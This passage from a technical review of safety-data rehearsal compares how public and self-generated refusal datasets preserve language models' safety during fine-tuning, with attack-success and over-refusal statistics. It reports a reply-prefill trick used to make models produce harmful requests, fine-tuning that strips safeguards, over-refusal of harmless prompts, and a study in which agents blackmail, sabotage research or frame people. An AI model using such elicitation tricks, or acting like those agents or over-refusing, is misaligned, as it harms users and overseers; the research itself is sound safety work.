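Aegis is not obviously cleaner than BeaverTails. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) report in *Aegis2.0* that most of its answers came from an early Mistral model that complied with many harmful requests, and that they did not check whether the answers were coherent. Aegis's annotators agreed about 74% of the time, less often than BeaverTails' annotators did, although the two rates may not measure the same thing. Disagreement over labels is therefore unlikely to explain why one dataset helps and the other harms.

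Refusals are the clearest difference. Because the Mistral model produced so few, Ghosh and colleagues instructed a larger model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, not to engage with harmful requests and collected 5,200 of its answers. Some refuse directly, while others explain the consequences, offer different help or steer the conversation towards something safer. These answers make up 30% of the 17,368 prompt-answer pairs, and a larger share once a developer removes the unsafe answers. The team also labelled answers separately from prompts, which distinguishes a refusal from compliance with the same request. When annotators had marked a whole conversation unsafe, the team used votes from three language models to decide whether the answer itself was harmful.

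Nobody has tested this explanation by removing the Gemma answers and repeating the experiment. Aegis also contains bad examples. When Zhang and colleagues selected its longest answers instead of random ones, Llama 3's ASR reached 53.74%.

Aegis also made OLMo 2 slightly less safe. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to only 0.60% of the GR-SAP test prompts, so most Aegis examples could only repeat what it already did or teach it something worse. The safer a model is at the start, the better a public dataset has to be to give a safer result than fine-tuning without one.

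### Keeping only the refusals

Zhang and colleagues also tried a selection method from Pham and colleagues that removes the answers most likely to reduce safety. They used WildGuard to select harmful requests that were met with refusals, sorted these by type of harm with a second classifier, and drew equally from each type. The table compares the resulting ASRs with those for random examples and for Self-Distill, in which the starting model rewrites the answers.

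| Dataset and model | No safety data | Random | Refusals only, balanced | Self-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, Llama 3 | 20.24% | 59.23% | 27.89% | 21.50% |
| BeaverTails, Qwen2.5 | 19.06% | 50.08% | 22.65% | 35.38% |
| BeaverTails, Mistral | 78.75% | 88.31% | 71.72% | 82.21% |
| Aegis, Llama 3 | 20.24% | 7.50% | 6.04% | 12.22% |
| Aegis, Qwen2.5 | 19.06% | 13.77% | 5.65% | 20.72% |
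| Aegis, Mistral | 78.75% | 37.77% | 32.90% | 39.90% |

Filtering lowered the ASR in every row. For Llama 3, it reduced the damage BeaverTails caused from 39 points to less than 8, which is the best evidence that the wrong kind of example causes most of the damage. But the filter removed compliant answers and harmless prompts together and also balanced the types of harm, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

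Fine-tuning with even the filtered BeaverTails examples left Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 less safe than fine-tuning with no safety data. For Llama 3, nearly all the remaining damage came from the two mathematics sets and the medical questions, where ASR was 15 to 18 points above the no-safety-data level. For the other four tasks, it was within four points of that level. The classifier may have let through some answers that only look like refusals, or Alpaca-7B's refusals may be too weak or oddly worded to help, but the paper tests neither possibility. The dataset does contain useful examples. Using their own method, which favours refusals that the starting model doesn't already give, Zhang and colleagues chose BeaverTails examples that lowered Llama 3's ASR to 13.70%.

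### Having the model write its own safety data

GR-SAP avoids public answers altogether. It relies on the chat format, the special layout that marks whose turn it is in a conversation. Models usually first meet this format during alignment training, and text they generate in it tends to resemble the data from that stage. Fang and colleagues use this in five steps:

1. They list 38 kinds of harm, such as animal abuse, cybercrime and privacy violation.
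2. For each kind, they tell the model that it has refused a specific request of that sort and ask it to repeat the request and explain why. They also write the start of its reply, "Sure, the specific request is", followed by an opening quotation mark. The model continues with a harmful request of its own. They collect 512 of these per kind of harm, or 19,456 in total.
3. They discard the most and least predictable requests, as scored by a small Qwen model, along with near-duplicates and requests that stray from the topic.
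4. They give the remaining requests to the model as ordinary prompts and record its answers.
5. WildGuard checks each answer. If it finds one unsafe, the team tells the model that the request is harmful and asks it to refuse, then uses the new answer.

The whole process takes about 13 minutes per model on a single H100, a high-end AI processor, and the examples can be reused for any number of tasks.

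At a mixing ratio of 10%, these examples brought the average ASR to 0.50% for OLMo 2, 0.58% for Llama 3, 10.70% for Qwen2.5 and 13.68% for Mistral, all lower than with no safety data. The method did clearly better than Aegis for OLMo 2 and Llama 3. For Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the two differed by only about one point, less than the variation between runs with Aegis. Self-written answers also need checking, since without the filters and the rewritten refusals they left Llama 3 at 5.91%, hardly better than the 6.28% with no safety data.

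### How close it comes to the original data

OLMo 2 is the only one of the four models with public alignment data, so it allows a direct comparison. Fang and colleagues found three safety datasets (CoCoNot, WildGuard and WildJailbreak) in its training material and rehearsed examples from them in the same way. The average ASR was 0.60% (standard deviation 0.10 points) with the original data and 0.50% (0.04 points) with the model's own, so the two did about equally well. With the original data, the ASR was the same as before fine-tuning.

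This is a weak test because OLMo 2 reached only 0.95% with no safety data, which left little room for any method to stand out. The comparison also has two opposing biases. Two of the four test sets come from the same sources as the original data, which favours the original data. The team used WildGuard both to select which of the model's answers needed rewriting and to score the final results, which favours GR-SAP. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 ranked the four models in the same order before fine-tuning, but gave very different average rates for Mistral, 37.25% and 23.60%.

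The MAUVE similarity scores from the previous section support part of the explanation for GR-SAP's success. Even before any filtering or rewriting, GR-SAP's prompts and answers were both closer to OLMo 2's original data than those of Aegis or BeaverTails.

But similarity can't explain why Aegis and BeaverTails had such different effects. Their prompts are about equally close to the original data, with MAUVE scores of 0.316 for Aegis and 0.309 for BeaverTails. The BeaverTails answers are slightly closer than the Aegis answers, at 0.265 against 0.219, yet BeaverTails raised OLMo 2's ASR to 14.01% and Aegis only to 2.53%. MAUVE compares the overall meaning of two collections of text, so it may give little weight to whether an answer refuses or complies, which matters most for safety.

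### When rewriting public answers fails

Self-Distill keeps the public prompts and has the starting model rewrite the reference answers in its own style. It works less well than GR-SAP, so using the model's own wording is not enough. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the rewritten answers undid nearly all the damage that BeaverTails did to Llama 3, but only about half the damage it did to Qwen2.5. With Aegis, the rewritten answers protected all three models less well than the originals, and Qwen2.5 ended up slightly less safe than with no safety data.

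Two differences between Self-Distill and GR-SAP may explain these results. In Self-Distill, the model rewrites an existing answer, so a compliant reference may lead it to write another compliant answer. In GR-SAP, the model responds to the request alone, and a classifier checks every answer. The losses with Aegis may have occurred simply because rewriting replaced clear refusals from Gemma with weaker ones from the smaller model. Zhang and colleagues did not report how many of the rewritten answers were still refusals.

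They also tested GR-SAP's data at their own mixing ratio of 1%. Random examples from it gave an ASR of 11.99% for Llama 3, 9.97% for Qwen2.5 and 53.67% for Mistral. Random Aegis examples gave a lower ASR for Llama 3 and Mistral, and a higher one for Qwen2.5. In the original method, up to half of the safety examples are requests that the model first answered unsafely. Such requests make up less than a tenth of the full set, so a random sample of 70 to 100 examples would contain only a few.

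## Should the answers refuse, and how long should they be?

The available tests support using safety examples that pair harmful requests with refusals, and a short refusal appears to be enough. Adding a reason may help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alike. However, most of the evidence on wording comes from models that were learning to refuse for the first time.

### Four types of safety example

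Pham and colleagues made the first systematic comparison. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 7B for three epochs on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus a few safety examples from the pool that Bianchi and colleagues had released. Although the whole pool counts as safe, some of its prompts are harmless and some of its answers comply. They used the WildGuard classifier to sort the pool into four types.

| Prompt | Answer | Example prompt | Example answer |
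|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | "Outline steps to steal from Starbucks." | Declines, calls stealing wrong and recommends legal alternatives |
| Harmful | Safe compliance | "Research religions with customs considered intolerable to others." | Lists some controversial practices and urges respect |
| Harmless | Refusal | "Research the laws regarding store robberies in Kentucky." | Warns that robbery is illegal and can lead to prison |
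| Harmless | Compliance | "Demonstrate how to cook something." | Asks what the user would like to cook |

They added 50 examples of one type at a time, about 0.25% of the mixture, and repeated the test with ten random draws. Refusals of harmful prompts consistently produced the least harmful models, while helpfulness stayed about the same for all four types. The paper shows these scores only in a graph, but the differences can't be very large, because fifty random examples from the same pool lowered the harmfulness score only from 2.37 to 2.16 on a scale of 0 to 4.

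In another of their experiments, which used 150 examples spread evenly over different kinds of harm, restricting the choice to refusals of harmful prompts lowered ASR from 23.40% to 20.39%, with an uncertainty of about three points on the second figure. There was little room for improvement because most answers in the pool already refuse. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that 1,922 of 2,163 answers from the same dataset (89%) open with a refusal and then explain it.

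Refusals are much rarer in BeaverTails, so Pham and colleagues repeated the test there. They had GPT-4o mini write refusals to prompts whose original answers annotators had labelled unsafe, which produced about 3,000 examples for roughly $0.70. At every sample size, these examples gave a lower ASR than random BeaverTails pairs labelled safe.

Neither test kept the prompts the same while changing the answers. The religion prompt in the table is much milder than the Starbucks one, so the advantage of refusals may come partly from the prompts that go with them. In the BeaverTails test, the prompts and the model that wrote the answers changed along with the type of answer. Pham and colleagues say they haven't verified why refusals work. Shallow alignment could be one reason, because a refusal trains the opening words that matter most, whereas a safe but compliant answer trains an opening that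 could just as easily lead to harmful content.

### Refusal, reasons or both

Kim and Kim compared different styles of answer to the same 256 harmful prompts from the Bianchi dataset. They used a large Llama model to rewrite each answer as a bare refusal, as reasons for refusing with no refusal sentence, and as a refusal followed by reasons. They mixed each set with 1,024 Alpaca examples and fine-tuned four base models for ten epochs. After training on reasons alone, Llama 3.1 answered a question about blowing up a house by saying that doing so is illegal and dangerous. It gave no instructions, and it didn't apologize or write "I cannot".

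The first figure in each cell of the table is over-refusal, measured on two sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The second is average ASR on four sets of harmful prompts, many worded to get around a model's safeguards.

| Safety answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 54% / 25% | 45% / 27% | 46% / 16% | 58% / 15% |
| Reasons only | 35% / 20% | 24% / 15% | 32% / 13% | 29% / 15% |
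| Refusal and reasons | 60% / 21% | 48% / 16% | 52% / 14% | 53% / 16% |

Adding a refusal sentence to the reasons hardly changed ASR, but it raised over-refusal by 20 to 25 points. The over-refusal figures are high partly because the judge counted any answer with a disclaimer as a refusal. For the Llama model trained on reasons, the refusal rate on the harmless XSTest prompts was 29% under this strict rule and 19% under a more lenient judge.

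On plainly worded harmful requests, ASR was 6% or below for every version. Reasons alone did slightly worse on one list, where Mistral's ASR was 6% instead of 0%, but both were 0% with GPT-5.1 as a second judge. The choice of wording matters more as the number of safety examples grows. With 2,048 examples, Llama refused 82% of the harmless prompts after training on bare refusals and 34% after training on reasons.

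These results are consistent with those of Pham and colleagues. An answer that explains why a request is dangerous and gives no instructions is still a refusal in substance, and WildGuard would probably classify it as one. Safety seems to depend on whether the answer withholds what the user asked for, with or without a standard refusal phrase.

Reasons that named the act, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal", led to less over-refusal than general ones, such as "this kind of behavior is illegal". For Llama, the over-refusal rate was 25% when the reason named the act and 37% when it didn't. For Mistral, naming the act lowered over-refusal from 25% to 16% but raised ASR on one list of harmful requests from 3% to 8%.

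### Fixed and varied phrasing

Much of the over-refusal seems to come from using the same opening every time. When Kim and Kim moved the refusal sentence from the beginning to the end, Llama's over-refusal fell from 60% to 44%. When they put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reasons-only answer, over-refusal rose from 35% to 55%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. In both cases, a fixed opening appeared only in answers to harmful prompts, so the model could learn to produce it whenever a prompt contained an alarming word and then continue in the same cautious way.

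The researchers tested this by adding refusal sentences only to answers whose prompts contained a chosen word, about 51 of the 256. With "shoot" as the word, the share of harmless "shoot" questions that Llama answered fell from 88% to 72%, while its answers to questions about killing, stealing and drugs barely changed. The exception was questions about money, which Llama answered less often whichever word they chose.

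Varying the phrasing helped less than removing the refusal sentence. Kim and Kim wrote 15 refusals in styles from formal to sympathetic and kept the reasons unchanged. Over-refusal was 15 points lower than with the original refusals for Llama, 11 for Mistral and 8 for Qwen2.5, but didn't change for Gemma. Three of the four models also answered more harmful requests. On AdvBench, a standard list of such requests, ASR rose from 1% to 10% for Mistral, 1% to 6% for Gemma and 2% to 4% for Qwen2.5, and stayed at 2% for Llama.

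All four were base models, so the experiment shows how wording affects learning to refuse. No published study appears to have made the same comparison on a model that already refuses. Zhang and colleagues came close when they fine-tuned aligned models on safety examples that all had the same answer, "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request." But they compared easy prompts with hard ones and didn't try another wording.

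The results may well differ for an aligned model. Examples that open with its usual "I cannot" would hardly change it at first, whereas examples that give only reasons would make that opening less likely from the first step. The model might learn to decline more selectively, or it might lose a reliable refusal before learning a replacement. Until someone tests this, the safer choice for rehearsal is probably to keep the starting model's usual opening and add a reason that names the request.

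### The longest answers

Choosing the examples with the longest answers can work surprisingly well in ordinary instruction tuning. Zhang and colleagues tried the same rule for safety examples, again adding one for every 100 task examples. The table gives the average ASR across their seven tasks.

| Model | No safety data | Aegis, random | Aegis, longest | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, longest |
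|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 20.24% | 7.50% | 53.74% | 59.23% | 50.19% |
| Qwen2.5 | 19.06% | 13.77% | 57.25% | 50.08% | 56.74% |
| Mistral | 78.75% | 37.77% | 83.11% | 88.31% | 86.44% |

Selecting the longest answers from Aegis turned a helpful dataset into a harmful one for all three models. Zhang and colleagues suggest shallow alignment as the cause, since a longer answer adds text without strengthening the refusal signal. But they don't report how many of the longest answers were refusals. They limited their own selection method to refusals of harmful requests and describe no such filter for this baseline.

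### How averaging dilutes the first token

Length can weaken a refusal simply through the way a training program calculates the loss. Suppose the program averages the loss over the T tokens of each answer:

$$\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p_t$$

Here p_t is the probability the model gives to the correct token at position t. The upward pull on the score of the first refusal token is then (1 − p₁)/T instead of 1 − p₁. If fine-tuning has lowered that token's probability to 0.70, the pull varies with answer length as follows.

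| Answer length | First token's share of the loss average | Pull on its score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 10% | 0.030 |
| 50 tokens | 2% | 0.006 |
| 300 tokens | 0.33% | 0.001 |

A 300-token refusal therefore protects its first token one-thirtieth as strongly as a 10-token refusal does. The other 299 tokens also train the model, but mostly to reproduce a particular explanation.

Many programs instead average over all the answer tokens in a batch, so the effect also depends on how long the task answers are. In a batch of 15 task examples and one refusal, if each task answer has 200 tokens, lengthening the refusal from 10 tokens to 300 raises the total from 3,010 to 3,300, and the refusal's first token loses only about 9% of its weight. If each task answer is a single letter, as in a multiple-choice test, the total rises from 25 to 315, and the first token's weight falls by a factor of almost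 13. If the program adds up the losses without averaging, the first token keeps its full weight however long the refusal is.

### Why compliance is the likelier explanation

Dilution can make a safety example useless but can't easily make it harmful. If the longest Aegis answers had been refusals with a weak signal, Llama 3's ASR should have stayed close to the 20.24% it reached with no safety data. Instead it rose to 53.74%, which suggests that many of these answers trained the model to comply with harmful requests. A refusal takes only a sentence or two, while a detailed answer can run to several paragraphs, so picking the longest answers tends to leave out refusals.

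The BeaverTails results fit this explanation. A random sample from that dataset already contains few refusals, so choosing the longest answers should make less difference. The changes were much smaller and went in both directions. Zhang and colleagues also compared the 100 examples their method ranked highest with the 100 it ranked lowest. The best examples usually had fairly short answers, while some of the worst had much longer ones. They concluded that length is not a reliable guide to an example's value.

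An extra experiment by Kim and Kim comes closest to a fair test of length, which would compare short and long versions of the same refusal. They cut each reasons-only answer to its first sentence, reducing the average length from 361 characters to 98, close to the 89 characters of the bare refusals. Llama's over-refusal was 31% with one sentence and 35% with the full reasons, compared with 54% for the bare refusals. Its ASR on AdvBench was 2% with either version of the reasons. The short and long versions also gave similar results for the other three models, so one sentence of explanation seems to be enough. The experiment didn't cover answers of several hundred tokens, where dilution would matter most.

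### Reasoning from a written policy

Some developers train models on much longer explanations. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,000 safety examples for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They started with about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and had 40,961 left after removing duplicates. They sorted these into eight categories, such as privacy and self-harm, and wrote a policy for each, with rules on when to refuse and how to respond. They then gave each request and its matching policy to DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, which wrote out its reasoning and an answer.

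GPT-4o then scored every example from 0 to 10 for safety, use of the relevant rules and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three. The team cut these to 1,000, keeping a balance of sources and categories, and trained five reasoning models on them for five epochs. On average, ASR fell by 40 points, and accuracy on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests fell by 1.1 points.

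To test whether the reasoning mattered, they removed it and trained three reasoning models and three ordinary instruction-tuned models on the final answers alone. The table gives the average ASR over four sets of harmful prompts, converted from the paper's safety rates.

| Model | Before training | With reasoning | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 64.2% | 9.7% | 45.9% |
| Qwen 7B, reasoning | 54.6% | 6.7% | 20.8% |
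| Llama 8B, reasoning | 44.3% | 5.4% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B, ordinary | 18.4% | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| Qwen 7B, ordinary | 19.3% | 6.2% | 2.5% |
| Llama 8B, ordinary | 15.0% | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The reasoning models needed reasoning in the safety examples, especially the smallest one, but the ordinary models did better without it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar style of long reasoning disrupts what an ordinary model has already learned about safety. This fits the evidence on opening tokens, because an example that begins with a long deliberation trains the model away from beginning with a refusal. Most rehearsal studies use ordinary models, so the STAR-1 results are a reason not to add long reasoning to their safety examples.

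Reasoning quality also mattered. When the team trained two Qwen reasoning models on 1,000 examples with lower GPT-4o scores, ASR was 24.0% for the smaller model and 16.1% for the larger, compared with 9.7% and 6.7% for the best examples. With 1,000 random examples from SafeChain, an earlier dataset whose reasoning doesn't cite explicit policies, ASR was about 33% for both. SafeChain also has different prompts, so the policies may not explain the whole gap.

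Training on STAR-1 also caused over-refusal. Two of the reasoning models gave acceptable answers to only 68.9% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, so explaining a policy in detail was not enough to teach them when it doesn't apply. Adding 915 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones raised the share of acceptable answers to 78.1%, but ASR rose from 6.0% to 9.7%.

STAR-1 is indirect evidence about rehearsal because it trained on safety data alone, so it didn't test whether the examples would keep a model safe while the model learned an unrelated task.

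### Explaining good behaviour

Anthropic found a clearer benefit from including reasons in the visible answer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of tests. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas, which lowered the rate only to 15%.

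The researchers then generated new answers with extra instructions in the prompt and removed those instructions before training. The new answers more often discussed the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the chance to misbehave. The best version lowered the rate to about 3%. Limiting each dataset to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the improvement didn't come from having more examples.

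A very different dataset worked at least as well with about a tenth as much text. In each example, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. After drafting each answer, Claude rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Leaving out that rewrite raised the misbehaviour rate to 19%, while leaving out a similar revision of the prompts raised it only to 2%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the content of the answers.

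Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone. Their experiments don't fully isolate why, because the extra instructions and the rewriting could also have improved the answers in other ways. The tests measured what an AI agent chose to do, not whether it refused harmful requests, and the aim was to improve a model's alignment rather than preserve it during a customer's fine-tuning. The findings are a good reason to compare refusals with and without explanations as rehearsal data, but they don't show which would last better through fine-tuning.

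## Which harmful prompts should be chosen?

Harmful prompts that the starting model still answers appear to make better safety examples than prompts it already refuses. Covering many kinds of harm also helps, but less, and mainly when there are only a few hundred examples. If the task data create a harm outside the usual categories, neither approach protects against it, and the safety data need examples from the affected area. However, training on prompts the model still answers mostly teaches it new refusals, some of which spread to harmless requests.

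### Balancing the kinds of harm

A random sample from a safety dataset contains more examples of the harms its compilers collected most, so a small sample may miss some kinds of harm. Pham and colleagues tried two ways to prevent this. They had a language model label every example in the Bianchi pool with one or more categories of harm. In category-balanced sampling, they drew the same number of examples at random from each category.

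In prototype sampling, they chose the most typical examples of each category. An embedding model turned each example d into a vector E(d), a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The centre of category j, which contains the examples Dⱼ, is the average of their vectors:

$$\bar v_j = \frac{1}{|D_j|} \sum_{d \in D_j} E(d)$$

An example's score is the cosine of the angle between its vector and the centre:

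$$\cos(E(d), \bar v_j) = \frac{E(d) \cdot \bar v_j}{\|E(d)\|\,\|\bar v_j\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The examples with the highest scores in each category go into the training data.

The table gives Llama 2 7B's harmfulness scores on the 0-to-4 scale, with the reported confidence intervals. Without safety examples, the model scored 2.37.

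| Safety examples | Random | Balanced | Balanced, refusals only | Prototypes | Prototypes, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 ± 0.06 | 2.13 ± 0.05 | 2.07 ± 0.04 | 2.06 | 2.09 |
| 100 | 1.84 ± 0.09 | 1.82 ± 0.20 | 1.59 ± 0.13 | 1.52 | 1.48 |
| 150 | 1.48 ± 0.11 | 1.32 ± 0.06 | 1.19 ± 0.14 | 1.23 | 1.20 |
| 250 | 0.95 ± 0.09 | 0.88 ± 0.07 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 350 | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
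| 500 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.61 ± 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.53 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Balancing the categories had a modest effect by itself. The largest gain was at 150 examples, where harmfulness fell from 1.48 to 1.32, though the two intervals just overlap. Keeping only refusals of harmful prompts lowered it further, to 1.19. At 100 examples, balancing alone lowered the score by only 0.02, and nearly all the improvement came from keeping only refusals. By 1,000 examples, a random sample contains about 40% of the pool and is unlikely to miss much, so the choice of method hardly matters.

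Balanced refusals also worked for models that had already learned to refuse. They lowered the harmfulness of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 from 1.28 ± 0.11 to 1.14 ± 0.05 with 50 examples, and from 0.83 ± 0.05 to 0.70 ± 0.04 with 100. Both the categories and the type of answer differed in this comparison, so it doesn't show how much the balancing contributed.

There is little reason to prefer prototypes. They did well with 100 examples but worse than random examples with 350 or more. The most typical examples of a category probably resemble one another, so adding more of them teaches the model little. The prototype scores have no intervals because the method always picks the same examples, but a second training run could still give a different result. When Zhang and colleagues compared prototypes with balanced sampling on aligned models, using only refusals, balanced sampling gave the lower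 ASR in four of six cases.

### Narrow training can look like broad safety

Broad coverage of harmful topics can seem unnecessary when ASR is the only measure. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, such as propaganda and targeted persuasion. Its refusal rate for these requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%. The average share of unsafe answers on three general sets of harmful prompts also fell, from 26.26% to 0.14%, although every training prompt was about politics.

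The model had become safer mainly by refusing far more prompts of every kind. Its over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. The team trained it on about 40,000 harmful prompts, with no unrelated task, so a few hundred examples in an ordinary fine-tuning run should do less damage. The result still shows why a test of coverage needs harmless prompts as well as harmful ones.

The same team wrote a harmful and a harmless version of each training prompt, on the same subject but with different intentions. Adding such data cut the refusal rate for harmless prompts in a separate set of pairs from 32.94% to 4.16%, while the rate for harmful prompts fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones may therefore do more to teach a model which prompts to refuse than adding more categories of harm.

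### When harmless task data create a new harm

A standard list of harms can miss one that a particular fine-tuning task creates. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on behaviour that is appropriate in one context and found that the models repeated it in contexts where it is wrong, which they call context confusion. For example, advising scientists to keep and share their data is good practice, but following the same advice with data from a mobile app's users can violate their privacy.

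The team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write three pairs of datasets, each with 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions. They removed the few training answers that an automatic judge rated as bad. They then fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen instruction-tuned models and averaged the results over three runs. GPT-5.6 Luna scored each answer from 0 to 100 for misalignment. The table shows the share of answers that scored 70 or more, as a range across the four models.

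| Training examples | Test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Handling people's private data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Describing dangerous acts by animals, soldiers or boxers | Keeping people physically safe | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

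One training example is advice to a wildlife survey to keep its raw sound recordings, because better software may later identify faint calls. A matching test question is whether a smart-home company should get consent before keeping background sounds from people's homes. The original Llama 3 recommended explicit consent, but the fine-tuned version recommended keeping the raw recordings and noted that they could reveal when someone is at home.

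The damage was mostly confined to the matching test questions. On three more general sets of prompts, the share of bad answers never rose by more than four percentage points, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem. Shared wording explained only part of the damage. When the researchers rewrote the privacy questions to have as few words as possible in common with the originals, the share of bad answers fell but stayed well above its starting level.

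GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the training and test questions to match, so the experiment shows that the effect can happen but not how often it does. The team found a weaker version of the effect in Dolly. They picked 391 examples in which the answer is a choice between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. The test questions replaced the options with groups of people, such as younger and older job applicants. Training on the 391 chosen examples produced more unfair answers than training on 391 random Dolly examples. When asked how to make a fair hiring decision, one Qwen model recommended giving priority to younger applicants.

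### Why thousands of general safety examples didn't help

Bakman and colleagues tried to prevent the problem with ordinary rehearsal. They added 500 to 4,000 question-answer pairs labelled safe from PKU-SafeRLHF and, in a separate test, the whole Bianchi pool. Neither reliably reduced the bad answers about privacy, even when safety examples made up 80% of the mixture, and adding more examples didn't steadily improve the results. Results for the other two subjects were similar, apart from modest gains in a few cases, such as the Qwen models on equal treatment.

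Poor labels can't be the whole explanation, because the Bianchi pool is mostly clear refusals. A more likely reason is that the test questions are not harmful requests. Someone who asks how to handle customer recordings needs sensible advice, and rehearsing refusals to help with theft or violence doesn't preserve the model's ability to give it.

The models' internal states support this explanation. The team recorded the hidden state (the list of numbers a layer of the network computes) at the last token of each question. Before training, the states for questions about research data and questions about privacy were very similar. The states for Dolly and XSTest prompts were much less similar to those for the training questions.

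Suppose a simplified layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W. If fine-tuning changes W by ΔW, the output changes by hΔW, so the outputs for two questions with similar values of h change in similar ways. Training the model to answer one question differently therefore also changes its answer to the other.

Two experiments suggest that this similarity is a cause of the problem. In the first, the researchers added the average change in hidden states on the training questions to the original model's states on the test questions. The original model then gave more bad answers without fine-tuning. In the second, they fine-tuned models while subtracting the average state for the test questions, which made the two kinds of question less alike. This reduced the bad answers in most cases, while the models still learned most of the training data. General safety prompts probably resemble the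 affected questions as little as XSTest prompts do, so training on them does little to reverse the change.

### A few dozen examples from the affected area

Examples from the affected area worked much better. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol write good answers to some of the test questions, added between 10 and 250 of them to the 1,000 training examples, and tested the models on the remaining questions. For equal treatment, 25 examples were enough to eliminate the effect. For privacy, 50 examples, or 4.8% of the mixture, brought the rate back to its starting level. For physical safety, the Qwen models needed 50 examples and the Llama models needed 10.

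This is close to a best case, because the added examples came from the same collection as the test questions. In practice, a developer has to predict where the new behaviour would be wrong. That may be feasible for a narrow task. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model to recommend keeping research data could write a few dozen questions about medical records, home recordings and app users. Predicting the problem cases would be much harder for a general instruction set like Dolly, which teaches many behaviours at once.

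### Easy prompts and hard prompts

The other way to choose prompts is by how well the starting model handles them. Zhang and colleagues gave harmful prompts from Aegis to Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. If a model refused a prompt, they labeled it easy for that model, and if the model gave an unsafe answer, they labeled it hard. They paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal and fine-tuned the models with either the easy or the hard examples. The hard examples gave a lower ASR for all three models, though the paper shows the results only in a graph.

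Because every prompt was paired with the same refusal, better answers can't explain the result. But the prompts may have differed in more than difficulty. The prompts a model fails on may be concentrated in a few kinds of harm or be less obviously harmful, and either could affect how well the training carries over to the test prompts.

The gradient formula predicts this result, because a model gets only a weak training signal from a refusal it already gives reliably. The easy examples in this test may have had slightly more effect than usual, because the fixed refusal began with "I'm sorry", which isn't how every model normally refuses.

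A single answer is also a crude measure of difficulty. If a model answers a prompt harmfully 5% of the time, one random answer has only a 5% chance of revealing this, while 64 answers have a 96% chance. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) collected 64 answers to each of 5,000 prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Three classifiers judged each answer by majority vote, and a prompt's difficulty score was the share of its answers judged harmful.

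Llama 3 8B never gave a harmful answer to 2,607 of the prompts and always did so for five. The researchers discarded both groups and paired each of the remaining 2,388 prompts with one of the model's own safe answers. They then trained one version of the model on the hardest half and another on a random half. In both cases, they alternated the harmful prompts with an equal number of harmless ones that looked like attempts to get around safeguards. They did the same with a smaller Llama model. The table gives the results on WildJailbreak, a test set with both harmful and harmless prompts of this kind.

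| Model | Measure | Before training | Random half | Hardest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | ASR | 11.5% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Over-refusal | 22.4% | 30.0% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ASR | 20.1% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Over-refusal | 14.3% | 52.4% | 66.2% |

Compared with random prompts, the hardest prompts lowered ASR by about three more points but raised over-refusal by 14 to 19 more points. Without the harmless prompts in the mixture, ASR was between 0.9% and 3.1%, but the models refused 79% to 91% of the harmless test prompts. The random half was already fairly hard because the researchers had removed every prompt the model always handled safely, so a comparison with easy prompts might show a larger difference. The researchers report only one training seed. Their evidence about rehearsal is also indirect, because the models weren't learning an unrelated task.

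### The safety adaptation score

Zhang and colleagues replaced their division into easy and hard with a continuous measure, the safety adaptation score. It estimates how much stronger the refusal is in a safety example's answer than in the model's own answer to the same prompt. Calculating it takes four steps.

1. Run the model on 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers to harmful requests, spread evenly over 20 kinds of harm. At each layer l, record the hidden state at the final token and average the states within each group. This gives a refusal centre, C_r, and a compliance centre, C_c.
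2. For any prompt and answer d, record the hidden state h(d) in the same way and calculate a refusal score for each layer:

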